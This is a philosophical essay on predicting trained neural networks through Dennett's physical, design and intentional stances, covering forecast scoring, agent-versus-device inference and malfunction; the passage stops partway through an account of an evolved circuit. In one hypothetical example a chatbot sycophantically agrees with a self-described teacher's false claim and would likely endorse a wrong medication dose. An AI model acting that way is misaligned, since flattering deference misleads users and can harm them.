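# Choosing among the physical, design and intentional stances to predict trained neural networks

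## The three stances and what a trained network is

The physical, design and intentional stances are three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system and its parts do what they are for. The intentional stance adds the assumption that the system acts rationally on beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced all three in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess-playing computer, but people apply them to almost anything, including clocks, mice and stockbrokers.

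Trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit the scheme badly. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not what the network learns, which is most of what people want to predict.

### One chess move, three predictions

Suppose a person playing against the computer leaves a knight where the machine can capture it. The knight is bait: some moves after the capture, the machine would lose a rook. Will it take the knight? (The case is close to one that Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, mentions in passing.)

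From the physical stance, the player would have to establish the machine's electrical state and trace the effects of the typed move through its circuits to the printed reply. Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor" that would still work in principle. An ordinary move involves too many variables for this to be practical. But only the physical stance can predict a breakdown, and some breakdowns are easy to predict without tracing any circuits, such as the failure of a flooded computer.

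From the design stance, the player works through the program's instructions by hand. If the program examines every line of play only four moves deep, and the rook falls on the sixth, the player predicts that the machine will take the knight. This method is tedious, though far less work than tracing voltages, and it assumes that the hardware runs the program without a fault. The player can choose how finely to divide the machine. Dennett's examples of basic parts range from strategy-generators and consequence-testers, through multipliers and dividers, down to transistors and switches. At every level, the player assumes that each part performs its task and ignores what it is made of.

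From the intentional stance, the player asks what the best move would be for something that wants to win. In Dennett's account, the predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The player assumes that the machine wants to achieve checkmate and keep its pieces, and that it knows the rules and the position. The player therefore predicts that it will see the trap and leave the knight alone. A decent player can make this prediction in a minute without knowing anything about the program.

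With the four-move program, that prediction is wrong. A forecaster using the intentional stance assumes, as in the design stance, that the machine works as designed, and also that the design is optimal. Any weakness in the design can therefore make the forecast wrong, and the forecaster cannot detect that weakness from the intentional stance. Dennett acknowledged that such predictions are precarious. The forecaster may not know what information or goals the machine has, the goals may not single out one best move, or the forecaster may play worse chess than the machine.

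Dennett defended the intentional stance on the grounds that it worked, and that nothing else worked for the best machines. In 1971 he already thought that the top chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent had to work out the most rational move and expect the program to make it. Even when this does not identify a single move, it rules out most of the alternatives. A typical position allows very many legal moves, but Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them.

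### When to move up and when to move down

The choice of stance is pragmatic. A predictor saves effort by moving up from physics to design to beliefs and goals, and moves back down when the predictions fail. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) draws Dennett's rule as a diagram, with efficiency as the reason for each step up and accuracy as the reason for each step down. It also argues that "design stance" covers two different assumptions, one about functions and one about a designer's intentions.

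Dennett's alarm clock shows when an abstract description is enough and when a more detailed one is needed. Almost anyone can predict when the clock will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. A more exact prediction requires a slightly lower-level description, of the gears. Predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires physics, because the clock's design doesn't cover that case.

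Moving up to the intentional stance can also be unhelpful. One can treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett objects that everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance is worth taking when there is some reason to think the system is well designed for its goals and when predicting it from its design or physics is impractical.

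When a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people seldom switch straight to the design or physical stance. If a friend ignores a warning, people usually guess first that she did not hear it, and doubt her rationality only much later. The chess player can likewise keep assuming that the machine is rational but suppose that it looks only four moves ahead. Dennett considers it normal, with both people and chess computers, to start with a high estimate of the system's rationality and lower it wherever its performance shows flaws.

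How much error to accept depends on how dangerous a mistake is and how much calculation the predictor can manage. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett imagines two people betting on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to make many mistakes. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he errs perhaps 5 percent of the time, but he has to work much harder on each bet. Both get rich, and Jones may make more money just by placing more bets. So no single stance is correct for a system. The chess computer's opponent does best with the intentional stance, the programmer who wants to improve it needs the design stance, and the person who repairs it needs the physical stance.

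These are all judgments about the stances as ways of predicting. Whether a system that can be predicted well from the intentional stance really has beliefs is a separate question. Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the intentional stance to imply nothing about the real nature of the thing.

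### How a language model comes about

A language model begins as an architecture, a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations that engineers choose. Most current models use some version of the transformer, which dates from 2017. The architecture doesn't set the values of the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The weights start out random, so at first the output is gibberish.

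The model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a forecaster often has to predict how likely a reply is.

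Training sets the weights. In the first phase, pretraining, a program feeds the network passages from an enormous collection of text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. Suppose a passage reads "The capital of Norway is Oslo", and the network gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.02. The program computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would raise that probability, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that raises it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve is called the training objective. In pretraining, it is the average logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next.

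Nobody enters a fact about Norway or a rule of grammar into the network. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed like ordinary software. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that result.

A network fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more, since many documents contain lists of questions. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust the same weights further. Some developers also train for personality. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic added "character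 training" with Claude 3 to give the model traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

Users talk to the assistant character, the helpful speaker that a post-trained model presents in conversation. This character is distinct from the network, whose weights can produce both the assistant's polite refusal and a villain's speech for a short story. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a theory on this distinction in *The Persona Selection Model*, the longer post behind Anthropic's summary. The distinction doesn't depend on their theory, which is that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and post-training brings out one of them and refines it.

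### Every weight readable, and no wiring diagram

The builders of a language model know its architecture and training objective. They can print out every weight and record every intermediate number the network computes on the way to an answer (its activations). But they have no account of the learned mechanisms, the steps that lead from "capital of Norway" to "Oslo", or from a request for something dangerous to a refusal. No one wrote those steps or can read them off the weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the network's individual units, its neurons, which become active in patterns that do not correspond to human concepts.

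A predictor could still follow the arithmetic, much as the chess player followed the program. An ordinary network with ten billion weights needs roughly ten billion multiplications per token, so a person doing one per second would need more than three hundred years to predict a single token. A computer needs a fraction of a second, but it does this by running the network, which gives the output for only one input at a time, and forecasters mostly want to know about inputs that nobody has tried.

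An engineer's wiring diagram of a radio has a symbol for every resistor, capacitor and transistor, each with its task, and the engineer can predict from those tasks what the circuit will do. Dennett notes that not every diagram is a design in his sense, because a diagram may carry no information about the functions of the things it depicts. A network's file of weights is that kind of diagram, complete and exact but with no functions marked on it.

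The brain also came without a wiring diagram, since no one designed it, so neuroscientists have to work out what its parts are for. They can record only a small fraction of a person's neurons at once, and they cannot copy the person, alter one connection and replay the same minute. Researchers who hold a network's weights can record all of its units, and they can copy it, alter one connection and rerun the same input. Their access is about as good as possible, but their knowledge of what the parts do is much closer to the neuroscientist's than to the radio engineer's.

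An example of Dennett's suggests that even with access that good, understanding may not follow soon. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid is on or off, and one rule fixes the next moment from the present one. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Nothing is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule predicts perfectly. One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of such cells. An onlooker who had no idea that this was possible would learn almost nothing from looking at the cells, even though seeing them all would make it easy to check a guess that they were computing chess moves. An onlooker who made that guess could work out White's best move instead of computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

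The comparison makes a trained network look easier to describe than it may be. Somebody built the chess player in the grid, so a short, correct description of the dots exists, and the builder could provide it. Nobody designed a trained network's mechanisms in this way, and it may be possible to describe all of them, or only some, compactly in terms people can follow.

Some researchers train networks to be easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The researchers could isolate small circuits behind simple behaviors, with parts that match natural concepts and few connections between them. But sparsity makes the models less capable, and keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, while the networks behind chatbots have billions. For now,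 anyone who takes the design stance toward a chatbot has to start from something other than a diagram of its circuits, such as what the training aimed at or what the developers say the assistant is for.

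## How to score predictions made from different stances

Suppose two people want to predict which requests a chatbot will refuse. One starts from what its developers trained it to refuse, and the other asks what a helpful but cautious assistant would want to do. Each can recall cases that went as expected. To find out whose method predicts better, they have to predict the same replies under rules agreed beforehand.

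### Setting the terms

Forecasters using different stances need a question whose answer nobody can dispute later. "Will the reply contain the instructions that the user asked for?" is better than "Will the chatbot be cautious?", because almost any reply can pass as cautious. It works better still if the person judging the replies hasn't seen the forecasts.

The level of detail required in a prediction can determine which stance scores best. Dennett conceded that the intentional stance cannot predict a politician's exact words or a trader's exact purchases, though it can predict with great confidence that the politician will side with the unions against his party. Someone who predicts a chatbot from its goals may likewise predict its refusals well and its wording very badly. Forecasters should pick questions that somebody needs answered, even if those questions don't suit their methods.

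Scoring also requires a fixed range of inputs, such as English requests that ordinary users sent last month, with test cases drawn from it at random. Random selection is needed because people who choose their own cases tend to choose the ones they feel sure about. The range matters because a good record on ordinary English requests is weak evidence of how well someone will predict responses to requests written in cipher.

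Each forecaster then writes down a probability for every case, along with their reasoning, before anyone sees a reply. The reasoning matters because a forecaster may claim to predict from the chatbot's goals while actually remembering how it answered a similar request. The forecasts should also be compared with a baseline. The obvious choice is the base rate, which is the share of such requests that the chatbot refused in an earlier sample.

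Finally, the forecasters should record how much time, computing and model access each prediction required. As Dennett's example of the two bettors shows, the more accurate method isn't always worth the extra work. Forecasters also shouldn't be allowed to run the network on the test request, because they would then be observing its reply rather than predicting it.

### Nine refusals in ten requests

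Log loss is a score for probability forecasts, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1 scores 0, one who gave it 0.5 scores 0.69, one who gave it 0.1 scores 2.30, and one who gave it 0 scores infinity.

Suppose a chatbot refuses nine of ten requests. For every request, Ada gives refusal a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.6. Cara gives 0.9 to the correct outcome every time, including for the one request the chatbot answers.

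| Forecaster | Loss on each refusal | Loss on the odd case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.105 | 2.303 | 3.25 |
| Ben | 0.511 | 0.916 | 5.51 |
| Cara | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.05 |

If the scorer only counted correct guesses, Ada and Ben would tie, since both expected a refusal every time and were right nine times. Log loss gives Ben the worse score because he was too unsure. It also penalizes overconfidence. If Ada had said 0.99 each time, she would have lost 4.70, almost all of it on the one case she got wrong. If a forecaster believes the chance of refusal is p but states q, her expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes.

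Ada knows only the base rate, though her score looks respectable. She would give the same 0.9 to a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a pancake recipe. No other single number would have scored better if used for all ten predictions, so predictions made from a stance have to beat her score to get any credit. Ben would have scored better by counting past refusals, however carefully he reasoned about the assistant's character.

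Cara beat Ada by 2.20 nats, but the whole margin comes from one request, so she may have been lucky. If the chatbot refuses each request at random with probability 0.9, nobody can beat Ada in the long run. A convincing test needs far more than ten requests, and several replies to each, to show whether the chatbot refuses some requests less often than others.

People are often worse at predicting a model's performance than they expect. In Carlini's (2023) online game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, players stated how likely GPT-4, as it was at launch, was to answer each question correctly. A player who left every answer at 50–50 would lose 0.69 per question. The average loss was higher than that on 26 of the 28 questions in Carlini's results. On the question that players misjudged most, it was 2.40, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 9 percent. A few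 very confident mistakes can raise an average a lot, and the model is long out of date, but the results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that nobody has scored.

### Stories told afterwards

An explanation written after the replies are known can't be scored, because it could fit any outcome and its author never gave any outcome a probability. Suppose an assistant refuses nine requests and answers a tenth. Someone could say that it refused the nine because it is cautious and answered the tenth because it believed the user was a nurse. If it had refused the tenth too, they could have explained that by caution as well. Dennett made the same complaint about astrology, whose successes he attributed to luck or to prophecies vague enough to fit almost anything.

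In *Real Patterns*, Dennett considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some stray dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It is usually shorter to describe the bars and list the strays, but as the strays increase, the list grows until describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, and an explanation that needs a new excuse for every failed prediction does not pass it.

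Log loss measures the same kind of saving. A forecaster's total log loss divided by 0.69 is roughly the number of bits needed to tell someone who has the forecasts what happened. Ten outcomes, each a refusal or an answer, take ten bits to send one by one. They take about 4.7 bits with Ada's forecasts and 1.5 with Cara's. They take none with a story that someone wrote after seeing the replies, but only because the story already contains the outcomes.

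A story like the one about the nurse can still be useful as a guess to test on new requests. One bad miss doesn't discredit a method that otherwise predicts well. Dennett also has Brown and Jones, the two bettors, interpret the same woman, Ella, in slightly different ways. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can fairly count it as one of the errors he expected to make, as Brown did when he was wrong about her dinner order. Over many predictions, their records might be equally good. An interpretation is in serious doubt when its defenders have to make implausible claims to save it, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

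### Devices and agents in a grid world

A difference in log loss converts into odds. Ada's total log loss is 2.20 higher than Cara's, and e to the power of 2.20 is about 9, so Cara's forecasts gave the ten outcomes about nine times the probability that Ada's did. Someone who began with equal confidence in both methods should now favor Cara's by about nine to one.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used this kind of calculation to compare two descriptions of a system, going only by its behavior. A device is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent does whatever best serves some goal. They intended the descriptions as formal counterparts of the physical and intentional stances. If an observer initially considers the two equally likely, then

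P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent description gives to the system's actions, given its inputs, and D is the probability that the device description gives to them. Each is an average over many hypotheses: A over possible goals, D over possible devices. Minus the logarithm of A is the total log loss of a forecaster who predicts each action before it happens and, after each one, updates her view of which goal the agent has. So the calculation respects the rule about writing forecasts down first.

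The test system was a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device description predicts its next move from the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. The agent description supposes that it is heading for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional mistakes. Orseau and colleagues got these losses:

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
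|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight route, the agent description scores better by 6.85 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 940 to one. It also scores better on the roundabout route, even though the triangle took 30 unnecessary steps. When the triangle runs in circles, the device description is favored by nearly 300 million to one. The agent description then scores worse than giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, which would lose 34.7 nats.

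The random walk shows why the base rate still matters. Guessing evenly among the four moves would have given a loss of only 138.6, lower than either description's, so neither description was useful. The formula still gives the device description a probability of 0.92, because it only ranks the descriptions that the observer supplies, even if all of them are bad.

In the switched-target case, the agent's loss of 30.30 comes from a model that lets the triangle change its goal along the way. An agent model that forbids switching loses 92.14, and the device description then has a much lower loss. When no switches occur, allowing for them adds at most ln(t + 1) nats to the loss after t steps, so there was little reason to forbid them. Still, whether the same walk is classified as purposeful or mechanical depends on which agent models the observer considers.

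The result also depends on the observer's priors. An observer who initially thought that only one moving triangle in a thousand was an agent would be almost undecided after watching the straight route. The number of goals on the list has a similar effect. If the observer had spread her initial confidence evenly over 4,000 goals instead of four, and only one of them fitted the route, the agent description would have scored about 6.9 nats worse, enough to cancel its lead. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

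They also discuss the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without the program's search through future positions. Describing this network as a device would mean listing a great many apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. But only a strong Go player can use that short description to predict a move. Orseau and colleagues recognize a version of this problem. One variant of their method penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest giving agents a lower prior to compensate.

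For someone predicting a chatbot, the most serious gap is that a footnote sets the design stance aside, so the comparison leaves out predictions based on what the developers trained the model to do. The mathematics allows a third description with its own prior, but somebody would first have to turn "it does what it was trained to do" into a probability for each reply. The "device" is also a table of reactions that would be the same whether the triangle ran on silicon or clockwork, so it isn't the physical stance in Dennett's full sense.

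### Whether anything fails to be an agent

A more basic objection comes from work on "as-if" agency, which studies what it means to treat a system as an agent without settling whether it is one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) represent a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They then attribute to it a belief about its environment and the goal of making some event happen at least once. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make that event more likely in the environment the system supposedly believes it is in.

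By this standard, every system has a permissible set of beliefs and goals. Some sets are trivial because they suppose an environment that grants success whatever the system does, which makes every behavior equally good. More surprisingly, for any system without randomness, there is a set that makes its actual behavior the only optimal one. This set only has to include the belief that any other action would permanently ruin the system's chances of success. A chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same input could then be treated as an agent, like Dennett's lectern, by supposing it believes that changing a single word would ruin its chances.

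One might hope to exclude such contrivances by requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in. That doesn't work either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution fits a system now, an updated version will fit it after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the twist that it also assumes that the system hasn't yet reached its goal. (The guarantee can fail for systems with limits such as a lack of memory.)

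The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), therefore questions whether anyone can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents by asking whether their behavior is optimal for some task. This is a good objection to using the grid-world probabilities as a test for agency. It is a weaker objection to using them to compare forecasts, because the theorems assume that the theorist already knows how the system would respond to every input, whereas a forecaster knows some responses and has to predict others.

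Under those conditions, the contrived goals predict badly. If the chatbot either refuses or answers each of ten requests, there are 1,024 possible sequences of replies, and so 1,024 goals of the form "produce exactly this sequence". A forecaster who gives them all equal weight predicts 50–50 every time and loses 6.93 nats, more than Ben. To do better, she has to favor some goals over others before seeing the replies. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet determine which attributions are better or more natural. Orseau and colleagues use priors to rank attributions, but the observer has to supply those priors.

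### The Martians

Predictions shouldn't be scored on accuracy alone, as a thought experiment in *True Believers* shows. It begins with an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians were intelligent enough to predict people in every detail from microphysics, much as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Looking at Wall Street, they would see only particles, yet they would know days ahead where the Dow Jones index would close. If they never needed to think of people as having beliefs, perhaps beliefs exist only from the viewpoint of less intelligent observers.

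No predictor can get a better log loss than Dennett's Martians, who predict human behavior from physics alone. Dennett argues that they would still miss a real, objective pattern if they didn't see that different physical movements can amount to the same action. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

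Dennett then has a Martian compete against an Earthling. They watch Mrs. Gardner take a phone call and hear her say that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to trace an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a crash at an intersection. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him, because he can't see how she knew that the person who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

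The Martian's calculations give the right answer but don't show why so little information was enough to predict it. Dennett attributes this to patterns of belief and desire, which persist through most physical disturbances. If one road is closed, the caller takes another and still comes home with the wine.

The Martian has missed more than a shortcut, even if, as a skeptic could answer, he could work out one at a time what would have followed from every other way of ordering the shares. To state what all those cases had in common, he would need a notion like "an order for 500 shares", which isn't a term of physics. Dennett also finds a flaw in his own story, since a Martian who bets against an Earthling is already treating her as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. The story is a good argument that the patterns are there whether or not anyone needs them, but it gives no reason to expect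 predictions from beliefs and goals to be more accurate than the Martian's.

*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment that put physicists in something like the Martians' position. Tiny nickel spheres on water, under an alternating magnetic field, assembled into snakes. With a plastic bead for a head, a snake swam about and picked up loose spheres, growing and speeding up as it did so. The physics is fully understood, yet one of the physicists joked about the snake's bad temper, and observers found it hard not to see a hungry predator. Beim Graben takes this to show that knowing the physics doesn't stop anyone from taking the intentional stance. It doesn't settle whether the stance predicts anything here. If hunger is more than a vivid description, the snake should turn toward loose spheres more often than chance, and someone could write down that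 forecast and score it.

A person who holds a chatbot's weights can run the network on a request to find out how often it refuses, but she can't learn from this which rewordings would leave the refusal in place. If she ran thousands of rewordings, she would still have to find a pattern in the results. A test with questions only about single requests will miss the difference between knowing individual results and knowing the pattern. It should also include questions about groups of requests, such as whether the chatbot will refuse a question about poisons in most of the ways a person might phrase it.

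## What counts as the design of a trained network

A forecaster who takes the design stance toward a chatbot assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. But what its developers wanted can differ from what training favored. The forecaster has to decide which of these counts as the network's design before she can predict its behavior or call an output a malfunction.

### Functions with and without a designer

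Vermaas and colleagues argue that Dennett used the term "design stance" for two different strategies. In the teleological version, the predictor assumes only that a thing has a purpose and that its parts have functions that serve that purpose. She assigns the functions herself, based on what she knows the parts can do. In the intentional-designer version, she also assumes that a rational designer assigned them.

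After a gas explosion, for example, investigators may conclude that an electrical switch functioned as a detonator because it gave off a spark. They are using the teleological version, since they don't suppose that anybody designed the switch to ignite gas. Someone who expects a doorbell to ring because its designer meant it to is using the intentional-designer version.

The two versions can give different answers. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and could have worked as electric cells, so they look like batteries if we judge them by what they would have been good at. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed these metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. Anyone arguing for that hypothesis has to consider what the makers believed.

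In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) considers an inventor "just another user", whose intentions are useful evidence but don't settle what the invention is for. His main example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. It was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions, and the proof is that it would have been a good one. Likewise, if an object would have made a bad cherry-pitter, that is evidence that it wasn't one.

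Splitting the design stance into teleological and intentional-designer versions upsets the order in which a predictor moves up from physics to design to beliefs and goals, and back down when predictions fail. The teleological version still belongs between the physical and intentional stances, but the intentional-designer version assumes more than any of them because it needs both functions and a rational agent who assigned them. When the teleological or intentional stance fails, a predictor can therefore consider what the designer believed before resorting to physics. Vermaas and colleagues mention shopping software that asks European customers for both their country and their state. The question seems irrational until one considers that the form's designer presumably had American addresses in mind.

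### Baker's dilemma

Predictions from the design stance assume that nothing is malfunctioning. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1987 that Dennett couldn't say what malfunction is without undermining the design stance. Her argument, as Vermaas and colleagues summarize it, starts with artifacts. An alarm clock that fails to ring is malfunctioning because its makers or users intended it to ring, so its malfunction depends on the intentional stance.

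Baker then asks about organisms. If a heart's malfunction also depends on intentions, the design stance collapses into the intentional stance, although Dennett holds that natural selection produced hearts. If it doesn't, hearts and clocks need different accounts, and Dennett wanted one account for both. He could keep one account by making a clock's malfunction independent of anyone's intentions too, but then the design stance tends to collapse into the physical stance. Vermaas and colleagues admit that splitting the design stance doesn't help, because they apply both versions to artifacts and organisms.

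In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2000) suggests a way to answer Baker. She defines the design stance as predicting that a thing will do what it was designed to do, whether by people or by natural selection. Someone who believes that an object is a smoke alarm can predict, without knowing what is inside it, that it will sound in smoke. A clothes dryer's circuit diagram shows how the dryer is supposed to work, so it helps with repairs when the dryer works differently. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* also argues that a device can have a function it is unable to perform.

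On this view, a heart's history of selection determines what it is for. That history isn't anybody's intention, and nobody could infer it from the heart's present physical state, so malfunction doesn't have to be reduced to the physical or the intentional stance. Baker could still object that clocks and hearts get their functions from different kinds of history. That objection is harder to handle for a trained network, because the same network has both kinds of history.

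Millikan also argues that the intentional stance depends on the design stance. Suppose someone can see one corner of a sheet of paper, where the marks match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. She has no reason to expect the hidden marks to match the rest of the city unless she thinks somebody drew a map. Similarly, a few rational-looking actions are a reason to expect more only if something shaped the system to act rationally. Vermaas and colleagues say that Dennett accepted this conclusion, which they take to show that the intentional stance presupposes only the teleological version of the design stance. A forecaster who expects a chatbot to keep giving sensible replies is therefore assuming something about what its training favored.

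### What the developers chose and what training found

The developers of a language model choose its architecture, its training objective and its data. The intentional-designer version works about as well for these choices as it does for a doorbell. If engineers built a model to take in only a certain length of text, a forecaster can predict that a passage beyond the limit will have no effect on the reply. If they left nearly all Norwegian text out of the data, she can predict that the model will write poor Norwegian.

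Nobody assigned functions to the learned mechanisms, so the intentional-designer version does not apply to them. A forecaster can still use the teleological version, but she has to propose the functions herself and test whether they help her predict anything.

Dennett describes a similar problem with robots. If a robot does something puzzling, its users can ask the designers what they had in mind. But the robot's design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways the designers didn't foresee, so their opinion is valuable but not final. The same is true of a trained network's designers from the start.

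Developers may also train several versions of a chatbot, test them all and release the one that does best. Vermaas and colleagues consider adding an "intentional selector stance" for things that somebody chose for a purpose but didn't make, such as a pebble picked as a paperweight. A forecaster can infer from the developers' choice that the released version did well on their tests, but not how it did so.

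### One wrong answer, three verdicts

Suppose a user writes, "I teach geography, and the capital of Norway is Bergen, isn't it?" and the chatbot agrees, although its developers wanted it to correct mistakes. Suppose also that users who mentioned their expertise in the post-training conversations were nearly always right, so raters gave high scores to replies that agreed with them.

If a malfunction is a departure from what the developers intended, the reply is a malfunction. This standard helps developers decide what to fix, but it doesn't help them predict when the error will recur.

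If malfunction means failing at the training objective, whether the reply is a malfunction depends on whether the raters checked facts. Raters who did would have marked it down, so it would count as a malfunction, and the forecaster could expect more training on similar questions to make such replies rarer. The reply would not count as a malfunction if the raters scored it highly, as they might have if they never checked.

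If malfunction means departing from what training actually reinforced, the reply isn't a malfunction. Training strengthened a habit of agreeing with people who claim expertise, and here the habit produced an error. This definition leads to the most useful prediction, which is that the chatbot will probably also agree with a self-described pharmacist who gets a dose wrong.

But the forecaster doesn't know what training reinforced. She guessed it from a reply she has already seen, and other guesses fit that reply equally well. Perhaps the model was trained on a lot of text about medieval Norway, where Bergen was an important royal city. She can test the two guesses by asking the same question without mentioning a profession. If the chatbot still says Bergen, her guess about expertise is less likely to be right.

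Millikan also distinguishes a mechanism that is broken from one that is working in conditions it wasn't selected for, a difference that the word "malfunction" tends to obscure. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, and the viewer sees a single object that belongs to neither picture in particular, although nothing is wrong with the eyes. If the guess about expertise is right, the Bergen reply is an error of the second kind. The network would be broken if a faulty chip corrupted its arithmetic.

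### From selection to function

The third standard relies on an argument that also supports many everyday explanations of what networks do:

1. Training kept what improved the objective.
2. So whatever it kept is there for that effect.
3. So a forecaster can predict it from that effect.

The opening premise is roughly true of each adjustment that training makes to the weights, taken as a whole. But the same weights also help to process other text, so an adjustment that makes "Oslo" more likely after one passage slightly changes the model's predictions after many others, including kinds of text that rarely appear in training. Training also keeps side effects that never improved anything, because they can remain as long as they don't make the model worse on the text it is trained on.

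Inferring that a feature is "there for that effect" has a similar weakness. Both Dennett and Millikan draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a feature and selection *for* it. Selection for hearts that pump blood was also selection of hearts that thump, but thumping isn't the heart's function.

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) made this kind of by-product famous. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that are always left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, they hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of breaking organisms into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each one. Someone who explains separately why a chatbot apologizes, why it often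 uses lists and why it overuses a certain word is open to the same criticism.

Millikan doubts that by-products matter much in rational behavior. She finds it barely conceivable that a frog's disposition to flick its tongue at flies in exactly the right direction could be an accident, but she thinks flexible, rational behavior across many situations is far too finely tuned to be one. Her argument is a good reason to think that training selected for a network's ability to translate between languages. It gives much less support to the claim that training selected for small habits, such as a favorite word.

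A by-product can still be predictable. Millikan describes a man who wins people over by admiring their children and pets. He isn't trying to, since he sincerely adores all children and animals, but anyone who knows him could predict the result. A forecaster can likewise predict a chatbot's favorite word from its past replies, whether or not the word serves a purpose, but she can't derive that forecast from the purpose.

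The last step, predicting what a mechanism will do from what it is for, requires a further assumption about conditions. Selection keeps a mechanism because it worked better than its rivals in the conditions common at the time. In Millikan's example, our ability to recognize faces depends on living among people whose faces differ, and identical twins can make it fail.

### A circuit that nobody designed

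In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the engineer Adrian Thompson (1997) reported an experiment in which all of these problems appeared. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used 100 cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip, each of which could connect to its neighbors and perform a simple logical operation. The circuit had no clock and no outside components for timing the input. A signal crossed a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasted about 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

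A computer began with fifty random configurations of the cells, tested each one on the real chip, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then kept the best configuration, made forty-nine new ones by combining and randomly altering the better ones, and tested those. After about 4,100 rounds, the circuit told the tones apart without visible errors.

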